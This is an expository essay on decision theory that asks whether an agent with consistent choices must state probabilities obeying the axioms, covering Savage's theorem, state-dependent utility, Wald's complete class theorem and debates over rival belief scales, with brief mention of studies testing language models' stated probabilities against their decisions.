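# Coherent choice and incoherent stated probabilities: whether a consistent decision-maker's beliefs must add up

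## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. In the standard version, the agent has a probability for each way the world may turn out and a utility, a measure of preference, for each outcome, and it should choose the act that has the highest utility on average. We can find out the agent's probabilities by asking for them, or by working out which probabilities would make sense of its choices. The argument over how stated probabilities relate to those inferred from choices goes back at least to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. A large part of it concerns whether an agent that chooses consistently must also state probabilities that add up.

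Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and, a minute later, puts the chance of no rain at 0.8. Exactly one of the two must happen, so her numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.4. She may still be able to make consistent decisions about the weather, depending on what she does with the numbers and on what "consistent" means.

### States, acts and utilities

Most of the vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), whose *The Foundations of Statistics* first came out in 1954. A state is one full way the world may be, which Savage called a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". If only rain matters, there are two states, rain tomorrow and a dry day. An event is a set of states. If the forecaster also cares whether the rain is drizzle or a downpour, there are three states, and "rain" is an event containing two of them. Savage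 held that the finer description does no harm in principle, though smaller descriptions are easier to work with.

An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home leads to a soaking if it rains and a walk with nothing to carry if it does not. Sometimes an agent does not know what an act would lead to even in a given state. Savage handles this by adding states. If the umbrella may leak, the two states (rain or no rain) become four, since in each the umbrella may or may not leak.

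Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives these values for a walker deciding about an umbrella:

| Act | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

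The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. More generally, if *p* is the probability of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*), which is less than 5 exactly when *p* is above one half.

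The choice depends on the utilities as well as the probability. The same entry keeps the probability of rain at 0.6 but changes the utilities to 4 for the encumbered walk, 2 for the wet one and 8 for the free one. The outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4, because the probability of rain needed to make taking it worthwhile has risen from one half to two thirds. Someone who sees the walker leave without the umbrella therefore cannot tell whether she thinks rain is unlikely or just minds getting wet less.

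### Probabilities and policies

A set of numbers obeys the probability axioms if no event gets less than 0, the certain event gets 1, and the number for "A or B" is the sum of the numbers for A and B whenever the two exclude each other. The last axiom is called additivity. It requires a forecaster who gives 0.2 to a downpour and 0.4 to drizzle to give 0.6 to rain. The axioms also imply that no event gets more than 1, because an event and its opposite must add up to 1 and neither can be negative. Giving 0.6 to rain and 0.8 to no rain violates the axioms, because additivity would then require 1.4 for "rain or no rain", which is certain and must get 1.

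Probabilities that obey the axioms have probabilistic coherence, but they can still be badly wrong. A forecaster in the Atacama Desert, where it rarely rains, is fully coherent if she says 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain every morning. For this reason, *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes coherence from accuracy and from calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about six in ten of the days for which she says 0.6.

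The forecaster's stated probability is the one she gives when asked. Her credence is her actual degree of confidence, and the two can differ because she may round, mishear the question or have some reason to sound sure. Probabilism, the view that a rational agent's credences must obey the probability axioms, concerns credences, so a slip of the tongue is not evidence against the view or against her rationality. Philosophers disagree about how credences bear on choice. Ramsey assumed, at least for idealised agents, that credences show up in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* objects that a person can surely have finely graded beliefs with no connection to preference or action. The forecaster might, for example, be 0.6 confident that it rained on the morning of some medieval battle and never face a decision that depends on it.

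A policy is the agent's whole pattern of choices across the decision problems it may face. Here it covers the umbrella, any bets on the weather, the washing on the line, and what to do with each if the sky clears at noon. Savage likewise treated a chain of decisions as a single choice of a plan made in advance, and summed up the idea as "Look before you leap". He thought it preposterous to plan a whole life this way and beyond human power to plan even a picnic, so people have to isolate a small problem and plan for that. But the policy is still the thing to judge, because a single choice can hardly be inconsistent. With the utilities in the table, taking the umbrella once fits every probability of rain above one half, and only another choice could conflict with it.

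### Three questions that run together

Someone who asks whether an agent is "coherent" may want to know whether its choices obey certain axioms, which are rules about preferences between acts and do not mention numbers. One of Savage's axioms is that preferences form an ordering. A walker who prefers an umbrella to a raincoat, a raincoat to a bare head and a bare head to an umbrella violates it. Another is that changing the prize should not change which event an agent would rather bet on. A policy has decision coherence when it obeys a given set of such axioms. An agent whose preferences form an ordering can still prefer to bet on rain when the prize is a dollar and on dry weather when it is a penny, so any claim of decision coherence has to name the set.

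A separate question is whether any probability would rationalise the choices. A representing probability is a probability distribution under which the agent's choices maximise expected utility. The agent need not have it in mind, or have heard of expected utility. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that expected utility is a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and that the theory leaves the procedure itself open. A walker who carries an umbrella out of habit may therefore still maximise expected utility. Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey all of his axioms on choice chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under some probability.

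Checking whether the agent's stated numbers obey the probability axioms requires only the numbers, while checking whether they equal the representing probability also requires the agent's choices. Stated numbers that equal a representing probability must obey the axioms, because a representing probability does, but stated numbers can obey the axioms without equaling any probability that represents the agent's choices.

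Savage granted that the obvious way to learn which of two events a person thinks more probable is to ask him, but he doubted that the answer had any bearing on the person's behaviour beyond what he says under questioning. His own test used choices. A man has taken two eggs from the icebox, one brown and one white. He names one and wins a dollar if it is good. Whatever happens, the experimenters exchange both eggs for sound ones, so nothing else depends on his answer. If he names the brown egg, Savage counts that egg as the one he thinks more likely to be good. The forecaster could similarly choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't. The prize is the same either way, so her utilities don't affect her choice, provided that a dollar is worth as much to her whether or not it rains. Savage also described a halfway method, which is to ask the person what he would do if someone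 offered him the bet. He thought it a compromise between economy and rigour as an experiment on real people, but just right for people who want to check their own decisions for consistency.

### How the answers come apart

Suppose that the forecaster who says 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for no rain also uses these numbers when she chooses. She scores each act by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the number she gave to its state and adding the results. With the utilities in the table, taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she leaves it at home. Dividing both scores by 1.4 gives 5 and about 5.7, which are the expected utilities for someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6/1.4 = 3/7 (about 0.43) and no rain 4/7 (about 0.57). Dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change which act scores higher. So as long as rain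 and no rain are the only two states, she always chooses like an expected utility maximiser whose probability of rain is 3/7. Her choices are therefore consistent, even though her stated numbers break the axioms and neither matches the probabilities that represent her choices.

Much depends on her using both numbers every time. If she had treated each as a fair price for a separate bet, she would have been open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to her but together lose money whatever happens. A second forecaster might state the same 0.6 and 0.8 but ignore the 0.8 and plan everything on 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. This forecaster takes the umbrella. Her choices are as consistent as her colleague's, and someone who knows only their stated numbers cannot tell which of them will take it.

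A person can also state coherent probabilities and choose inconsistently. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. Offered a dollar on whichever side she likes, she picks rain, but offered a penny, she picks no rain. She sticks to each choice even if the other side carries a tiny bonus, which is Savage's way of checking that she is not simply indifferent. The dollar choice makes sense only if rain is more likely than not, and the penny choice only if it is less likely than not, so no probability fits both. Her stated probabilities play no part in what she does. Savage saw that real people might behave a little like this, because a penny may not be worth careful thought. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort, and admitted that this is far from true in complicated cases.

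A milder version is harder to catch. This forecaster also says 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, but she stakes every prize, large or small, on no rain. Her stated probabilities obey the axioms. Her bets are also consistent with each other, and any probability of rain below one half would rationalise them. The fault, if it is one, is that her bets don't match her stated probabilities, and an examiner would need to see both to find it.

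### Why the question has become practical

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, will answer either kind of question. A researcher can ask a model how likely it is that a patient has a disease and then, in a fresh conversation, have the same model make a decision about the same patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, do this because a model's stated probability may be just text, unconnected to its decisions. A medical system that asks a patient too few questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating each question as a burden on the patient, and developers would need to repair the two faults differently. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests only the stated numbers, against an identity that the probability axioms imply, and notes that many proposals for safer AI rely on probabilistic judgment. *Training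 Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) examines whether training can get small models to follow a coherent decision procedure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask the more basic question of whether attributing beliefs to a model helps anyone predict its answers. If it does not, Wilder argues in a separate essay, then many questions about whether such systems are "aligned" with human interests are ill-posed.

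## What the axioms of choice prove about probabilities

Savage's 1954 theorem is the best-known derivation of probabilities from consistent choices. He assumed nothing about an agent's opinions, only that its preferences between acts satisfy seven axioms, P1 to P7, and he derived a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. He thought the axioms predicted people's behavior only crudely. He valued them mainly as a way to check his own decisions for consistency, much as people use logic to check their beliefs.

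### The seven axioms

P1 is that the agent can rank all acts. Given any two, it prefers one or is indifferent between them, and its preferences never run in a circle. The axiom excludes a walker who prefers an umbrella to a raincoat, a raincoat to a bare head, and a bare head to an umbrella. It also excludes anyone who cannot compare some pair of acts. Savage considered leaving some pairs unranked, to allow for the feeling of being undecided, but guessed that this approach would be unfruitful.

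P2 comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat was, so he decides to buy. This form of the principle refers to what the agent would prefer if it knew something. Savage's theory had no term for knowledge, so P2 refers only to acts. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are. For example, suppose one bet pays ten dollars on drizzle, another pays ten dollars on a downpour, and neither pays anything on a dry day. An agent that prefers the drizzle bet must still prefer it when both bets also pay a hundred dollars on a dry day. Some otherwise orderly rules of choice violate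 this axiom, and Savage's theorem does not apply to them.

P3 requires that the agent's preferences between outcomes not depend on the state. If it prefers one outcome to another, it must also prefer it given any event that it does not treat as practically impossible. Someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic may prefer the bathing suit, then change her mind on learning that there is no water nearby. Savage argued that this is compatible with P3, because buying the bathing suit is an act, and its outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends. An outcome of buying the racket might be sitting on a beach and fiddling with it while everyone else swims. He thought that her preferences between outcomes this detailed would stay the same wherever the picnic took place. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, trace both P2 and P3 to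 Savage's informal principle, and show that the two axioms strengthen the same basic dominance condition in different ways.

P4, the axiom behind the example of the dollar and the penny, requires that the size of the prize not change which event the agent would rather bet on. P5 requires only that the agent prefer at least one outcome to another, because if it were indifferent between all outcomes, its bets would reveal nothing about its beliefs.

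P6 requires that the states can be divided finely enough. If the agent prefers one act to another, there must be a way to split the states into finitely many events, each so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them, to any other outcome, leaves the preference unchanged. Savage defended a simpler version with a coin. If you would rather bet on rain than on snow, you should still prefer the bet on rain when the bet on snow also pays if the coin produces one particular sequence of heads and tails, provided the sequence is long enough. The coin doesn't have to be fair. But P6 cannot hold with a finite number of states, so the forecaster's states have to include something like a coin that she could keep tossing.

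P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Roughly, if an agent likes every outcome of one act at least as much as a second act, it must like the first act at least as much as the second. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) report that Hartmann derived one of the seven axioms from the other six in 2020, and they prove that none of those six follows from the other five. The encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* identifies the redundant axiom as P3. An agent that obeys the other six therefore has preferences between outcomes that do not depend on the state.

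### From bets to an ordering of events

The bet on the two eggs can be made with any pair of events. Savage counts one event as more probable than another if the agent would rather stake a prize on it. Under P4, the agent's choice is the same for every prize, so the comparison depends only on the events. Under P1, the comparisons form a single ranking, from the impossible event at the bottom to the certain event at the top.

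The ranking also has a property that leads to additivity. Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison leaves the comparison unchanged, provided that the added event excludes both of the others. Suppose the forecaster would rather bet on a downpour than on snow, and both bets are then changed to pay out on drizzle as well. The original bets both paid nothing on drizzle, and the new ones both pay the prize. Under P2, an outcome that two bets share cannot affect the preference between them, so she must also prefer betting on "downpour or drizzle" to betting on "snow or drizzle". Probabilities behave the same way, because adding 0.4 to two numbers does not change which is larger.

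### From an ordering to one probability

A ranking of events does not always determine their probabilities. If rain and no rain are the only states and the forecaster would rather bet on rain, any probability of rain above one half fits her preference. With more states, there may be no assignment of probabilities that fits the ranking. In a note to his second edition, Savage credits Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with showing in 1959 that this can happen even when a ranking of finitely many events has all the properties above.

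P6 solves both problems by giving the agent finely divided events to compare other events with. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin ten times and regards all 1,024 sequences as equally likely. She would rather bet on rain than on a list of 614 of them, but would rather bet on a list of 615 than on rain. Her probability of rain then lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 and 0.6006. Twenty tosses give more than a million sequences, so the same procedure locates the probability to within a millionth.

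Savage's proof needs only nearly equal pieces. He divides the states into *n* events such that no *r* of them together are more probable than any *r* + 1. For a given event, he finds *k*, the largest number of pieces that can be combined without being more probable than the event. The probability of the event is the limit of *k*/*n* as *n* grows. Any probability that agrees with the ordering must lie between (*k* − 1)/*n* and (*k* + 2)/*n*. The width of that interval, 3/*n*, shrinks towards zero, so there can be only one such probability.

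He then proved that the agent's preference among acts with finitely many outcomes depends only on how probable each outcome is under each act, not on which events produce the outcomes. This let him assign utilities by a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed for gambles with known chances. On a scale where the soaked walk has a utility of 0 and the free, dry walk has a utility of 10, the dry but encumbered walk has a utility of 5 if the walker is indifferent between it and a gamble that gives her an even chance of the other two. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

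### What the theorem concludes

If an agent's preferences obey Savage's axioms, there is a probability and a utility that does not depend on the state such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Only one probability fits the preferences in this way. The utility is also unique, except that its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

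The theorem does not cover what the agent says. An agent could satisfy all the axioms while stating probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for no rain, or while refusing to state any.

The probabilities that a representation theorem assigns to an agent also need not be the agent's credences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, draw a comparison with a cash machine, which we can represent as a tireless bank teller although it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, is hit on the head and wakes up with Moriarty's credences and utilities but keeps his own preferences. Holmes is now confident that a certain act would endanger Irene Adler, and he would like to endanger her, but he still prefers to keep her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities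 as before, and they no longer describe what he believes.

An argument for probabilism that starts from the theorem therefore also needs the premise that if an agent's preferences fit a unique probability and utility, these are the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, calls this premise Representation Accuracy. Its defenders usually treat belief as whatever combines with desire to produce preferences. Ramsey defined degrees of belief in roughly this way, and Patrick Maher described probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". Christensen objects that beliefs also have effects besides producing preferences. Someone who thinks there is a stranger in the house becomes afraid, and a patient who thinks she has taken an effective drug may improve because she thinks so. He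 sees no reason to let the connection with preference alone settle what a belief is. He adds that a being with no preferences could still use evidence to form more or less confident views about the world.

Some decision theorists avoid the gap by making no claim about a separate state of belief. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes this orthodox reading, on which probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructions out of preferences, and to have them is to have preferences of the right form. Expected utility can then no longer serve as advice, because if the walker's preferences do not match a calculation, the numbers in it were not hers. The theorem also has no bearing on probabilism as a claim about credences, because the constructed probabilities need not be the agent's degrees of confidence.

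### What makes the probability unique

The representing probability is unique only if expected utility is the rule that connects probabilities to choices. Under a different rule, other numbers can fit the same preferences, including numbers that break the probability axioms. Lyle Zynda constructed such an example.

Uniqueness also depends on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose the walker's choices fit a probability of 0.36 for rain and 0.64 for no rain, with the utilities from the umbrella table. The same choices also fit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 if we multiply every utility in the rain state by 0.72 and every utility in the dry state by 1.28.

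| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probabilities* | *0.36* | *0.64* | |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 6.4 |
| *Probabilities* | *0.5* | *0.5* | |
| Take the umbrella | 3.6 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 12.8 | 6.4 |

The expected utilities are the same because 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 and 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This holds for every act, so no choice between acts can distinguish the two descriptions. The expected utilities also stay the same for any other nonzero probabilities if we multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability of that state and divide them by the new one.

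Savage's theorem gives 0.36 because only that description assigns the encumbered walk the same utility in both states. But the walker may be 0.5 confident of rain and simply care less about everything on a rainy day. Her preferences would still obey the axioms, since P3 requires only that her outcomes keep the same order in each state, and they do. If she then states 0.5 for rain, neither her statement nor her choices are wrong, even though the theorem gives 0.36.

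The economist Robert Aumann raised this kind of difficulty in a letter to Savage, which Jacques Drèze later printed in a collection of essays as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Aumann's example, a man's beloved wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she is as likely to survive as not. He can bet on either her survival or the toss of a fair coin, with a prize of a hundred dollars in both cases. He would probably bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Someone who looked only at his bets would conclude that he thought her more likely than not to live.

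As with the picnic, the outcomes could be described more fully, as "a hundred dollars with my wife alive" and "a hundred dollars without her", but because Savage's acts can assign any outcome to any state, the man would then have to rank an act that gives him the hundred dollars and a living wife in the very state in which she dies. Savage admitted the difficulty in his reply but was prepared to accept such acts, saying he could imagine the wife dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health. The main question is still whether it is reasonable to ask an agent to rank such acts. If it is not, the theorem needs preferences that the agent does not have.

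Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem can arise without anything as dramatic as a death. Suppose there are three states, and a dollar is worth 100 yen in the first, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in any of the three states. If dollars have a constant value, each state has a probability of one third. But the agent must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. If yen have the constant value instead, and utility is proportional to yen at these small stakes, the probabilities are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37, or about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The agent's choices are the same in both cases, but the probabilities depend on which currency the observer treats as having constant value. The two currencies cannot both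 have constant value when the exchange rate varies between states.

In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms within Savage's framework for an agent whose utilities vary with the event. The agent's choices do not determine unique probabilities under these axioms, so they propose an economic reason for selecting one set. An observer who wants to know the agent's credence needs a reason like this, or evidence other than the agent's choices between acts.

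The probability may also fail to be unique in a theory that keeps expected utility but does not separate acts from states and outcomes. Richard Jeffrey set out such a theory in 1965, with a representation theorem that Ethan Bolker had proved. In it, an agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that rain and no rain each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of −1 and 1, which average 0. We can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + *D*/2, where *D* is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. No rain then has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, while rain has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. The average is still 0. As long as the factor is positive for every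 proposition, the new probabilities obey the axioms and the ranking is unchanged, so the same ranking is compatible with rain being as likely as no rain or only a third as likely. Such adjustments are impossible only if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below.

### Wald's route through dominated policies

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald reached probabilities from a much weaker idea about choice, that people should avoid dominated policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose the dominated one. In the preface to his second edition, Savage wrote that careful study of undominated policies leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he added that he did not mean such words with mathematical finality.

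In a finite decision problem, each policy has a utility in each state. The agent may also choose a mixture, in which a chance device with known odds picks the policy. The utility of a mixture in a state is the average of the utilities of its policies there. By Wald's complete class theorem, if no mixture dominates a policy, then there are nonnegative weights for the states, not all zero, that give the policy the highest weighted sum of utilities.

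Two more ways of dealing with the weather show how this works:

| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |
| Wear a raincoat | 4 | 7 |
| Carry a paper parasol | 1 | 8 |

No single act dominates the parasol. But tossing a fair coin to choose between wearing the raincoat and walking empty-handed gives an average of 2 in rain and 8.5 on a dry day, which is better than the parasol in both states. The parasol therefore cannot have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. No mixture dominates the raincoat, so some weights must give it the highest sum. With weights of 1 and 1, for example, the raincoat gets 11, the umbrella and walking empty-handed get 10 each, and the parasol gets 9.

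The proof is geometric. Each act is a point on a graph, with its utility in rain on the horizontal axis and its utility on a dry day on the vertical axis. The acts and their mixtures fill a region with straight edges and no dents. If no mixture dominates the raincoat, the region contains nothing above and to the right of the raincoat's point. There is then a straight line through that point that does not slope upwards and has the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two weights, and because the line does not slope upwards, neither weight is negative. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

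The theorem guarantees that weights exist, but not that they are unique. The raincoat has the highest sum whenever the weight on rain is between three quarters of the weight on no rain and twice that weight, which corresponds to any probability of rain from 3/7 to 2/3. The theorem also assumes that the utilities are already on a common scale across states. Doubling all the utilities in the rain state and halving the weight on rain would leave every sum unchanged, so the weights are no better than Savage's probability at separating how likely the agent thinks rain is from how much it cares about what happens in the rain.

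The theorem doesn't require the weights to add up to 1. Multiplying both weights by 50 turns the scores of 11, 10, 10 and 9 into 550, 500, 500 and 450, and the raincoat still scores highest. Any positive multiplier leaves the ranking of any list of acts unchanged, just as dividing the forecaster's scores by 1.4 didn't change her choice. By convention, statisticians divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1, because this turns the score into an average and the weights into probabilities.

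The other two probability axioms, non-negativity and additivity, have stronger support. If rain had a negative weight, an act's score would rise when its outcome in the rain got worse, so the agent could prefer a dominated act. Additivity holds because each score is a sum over states, so an event's weight is the sum of its states' weights. Rescaling all the weights by the same positive factor leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but rescaling only some of them can change the choice. If the weights of 1 and 1 become 3 and 1, for example, the umbrella scores 20 and the raincoat 19, so the agent switches to the umbrella.

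## One set of choices, several scales of belief

Multiplying all of an agent's weights by the same number does not change its choices. Other changes to the numbers also leave its choices the same, provided that the rule for scoring acts changes to match. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, used this to challenge the usual argument for probabilism. If an agent's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, we can describe it as having coherent credences, but we can also describe it as having degrees of belief that break the probability axioms. Only the assumption that beliefs and utilities combine by the expected utility rule rules out the second description.

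### Zynda's belief function

Zynda starts with the agent's representing probability, *p*, and defines a second function, *b* = 9*p* + 1, which gives the impossible event 1 instead of 0 and the certain event 10 instead of 1. If the walker with the umbrella has a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, her values of *b* are 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, but the certain event gets 10, so *b* is not additive. Instead, when A and B exclude each other, *b*(A or B) = *b*(A) + *b*(B) − 1.

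The walker cannot just multiply these numbers by her utilities and add the results, so Zynda changes the scoring rule too. For each event, the walker multiplies the utility by *b* and then subtracts the utility from the product.

| Act | Rain (*b* = 6.4) | No rain (*b* = 4.6) | Score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6.4 × 5 − 5 = 27 | 4.6 × 5 − 5 = 18 | 45 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 6.4 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36 | 36 | 4 |

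Each score is nine times the expected utility, because (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*. The two rules rank all acts in the same order, so no choice can show which rule the walker is using.

The new numbers don't have to be a linear function of the old ones. The philosopher Edward Elliott gives a general recipe in a recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. The recipe applies a function to all the agent's probabilities and undoes it when scoring acts. Any function works if it turns different probabilities into different numbers. If the function is 10 to the power of *p*, for example, the numbers for exclusive events multiply instead of adding. The walker's numbers become about 3.98 and 2.51, and their product is 10, the number for the certain event. Meacham and Weisberg use 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which breaks all the axioms. It gives −2/3 to an event of probability one quarter,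 0 to an event of probability one half, and infinity to the certain event.

### An agent that squares its numbers

These functions produce numbers that are obviously not probabilities, but a square-root scale is harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster says 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for no rain, and squares both numbers before using them to weight outcomes. The squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. With the utilities in the table, taking the umbrella scores 0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 5 = 5, and leaving it scores 0.36 × 0 + 0.64 × 10 = 6.4. These are the expected utilities for an agent with a probability of 0.36 for rain and 0.64 for no rain. The scores match for every other act too, so the forecaster makes the same choices as that agent.

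Her numbers combine by a rule of their own. When A and B exclude each other,

*b*(A or B) = √(*b*(A)² + *b*(B)²).

For "rain or no rain", this gives √(0.36 + 0.64) = √1 = 1, so the certain event still gets 1. Suppose she also says 0.36 for a downpour and 0.48 for drizzle. The rule gives √(0.1296 + 0.2304) = √0.36 = 0.6 for rain, the number she stated. The impossible event gets 0 and nothing gets less than 0, so additivity is the only axiom she breaks.

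She does have to square the numbers before using them as weights. Another forecaster might use them without squaring. With two states, as before, taking the umbrella then scores 7 and leaving it scores 8. If he divides rain into a downpour at 0.36 and drizzle at 0.48, taking the umbrella scores 0.36 × 5 + 0.48 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2, while leaving it still scores 8. He now takes the umbrella, although he has learned nothing about the weather and has only described it in more detail. The forecaster who squares gets 5 and 6.4 under either description. Elliott points out that, in general, the expected utility rule gives each act one definite score only if the numbers it uses are additive.

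We could tell these two forecasters apart by their choices, even without the finer description. Suppose we offer each of them either a dollar if it rains or 40 cents for certain, and both value money in proportion to its amount. The one who uses his numbers directly behaves as if rain had a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, so he takes the bet. The one who squares hers behaves as if it were 0.36, so she takes the 40 cents. But no choice could distinguish her from a colleague who states 0.36 and 0.64 and maximises expected utility.

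### Whether rival numbers are rival beliefs

The forecaster says 0.6 for rain and this colleague says 0.36, but Patrick Maher's account of probability implies that they have the same beliefs. He held that an attribution of probabilities and utilities is correct when it belongs to an interpretation that makes good sense of the person's preferences, and better sense than any competing interpretation. He thought that if all of a person's preferences maximise expected utility under some probability, that probability interprets them perfectly. The forecaster's probability of rain would therefore be 0.36, even though she says 0.6. Some researchers take a similar approach to language models, inferring a model's beliefs from the overall pattern of its answers.

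Christensen reports that Zynda agreed with Maher and thought we could prefer the coherent description on pragmatic grounds. So Zynda meant his argument to show what else a defender of probabilism needs if credences are real states of mind, rather than to refute probabilism. The defender could retreat to a purely qualitative notion of belief, on which people are more or less confident of things but not to any numerical degree. Or she could look for other reasons, such as simplicity, to think the coherent description is the only true one.

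Meacham and Weisberg reject the interpretive approach. They imagine that drinking a glass of whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink and does so. An expected utility maximiser who disapproved of drinking could have had the same preferences. If Jones's preferences only had to be interpretable as maximising expected utility, he would have made no mistake, even though he failed to do what his own beliefs and desires recommend.

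Meacham and Weisberg also argue that a definition of credence in terms of choice is either false of real people or of little interest. If the definition is meant to describe people, it conflicts with much evidence. Some drivers, for example, go three miles further to save ten cents a gallon, even though the extra petrol costs more than they save. Insisting that these drivers love a bargain so much that the trip maximises their expected utility would reduce utility to whatever remains of a preference after we subtract belief. If the definition is simply stipulated, it implies that most people have no credences, because their preferences violate the axioms. Anyone who did have credences would automatically be coherent, so telling people to be coherent would be pointless. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence as a theoretical notion developed from the ordinary notion of confidence, and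 to leave it to psychologists to find out how it works.

Christensen also refuses to define belief by preference, but he tries to save the argument for probabilism. He replaces the definition with a norm he calls Informed Preference, on which an ideally rational agent prefers a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A if and only if she is more confident of B than of A. People can violate this norm, but he thinks it irrational to do so. A rational agent's preferences obey the axioms, and her credences match her preferences as the norm requires. Only the representing probability matches them in this way, so her credences must equal it. Christensen thinks that Informed Preference would appeal to people who have never heard of additivity, and that the argument therefore does not assume its own conclusion.

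The weak point is the claim that only one set of credences matches the preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem shows only that a single *probability* function matches them. Every function that ranks events in the same order also satisfies Informed Preference, including many that are not probabilities. The forecaster who squares has credence 0.8 in no rain and 0.6 in rain, and she would rather stake a dollar on no rain, so she obeys the norm.

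We could exclude her numbers with the stronger norm that a rational agent's preferences must maximise expected utility relative to her own credences. Christensen had already considered and rejected this norm because the standard definition of expected utility presupposes a coherent probability, so an argument for probabilism cannot start from it.

### One belief in different units

Another reply is that the extra functions describe the same beliefs on different scales. Perhaps 0.6 on the forecaster's scale and 0.36 on her colleague's are the same degree of confidence, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Meacham and Weisberg think this reply saves Christensen's argument but gives up too much. If every function with the same order describes the same belief, then only the order is real, and we can no longer say that someone is *much* more confident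 of one thing than of another. They give an example in which the size of the difference in confidence seems to matter. You hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might need a moment to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

Elliott agrees that the order is not enough, but denies that a change of units destroys everything else. He compares credence with length. When we lay two planks end to end, their lengths in metres add. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, so that a one-metre plank gets 10 and a two-metre plank gets 100. We would then multiply the numbers to get 1,000 for the two planks together. We could still tell that the second plank is twice as long as the first, because 100 is the square of 10. We would also have to rewrite laws of physics such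 as Hooke's law, which says that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches, but springs would behave as before.

On Elliott's view, changing from *p* to *b* is like this, as long as the scoring rule changes to match. Both versions describe the same psychological state, which exists independently of the agent's preferences and helps to cause them. So the forecaster who squares could have the same credences as the colleague who states 0.36 and 0.64.

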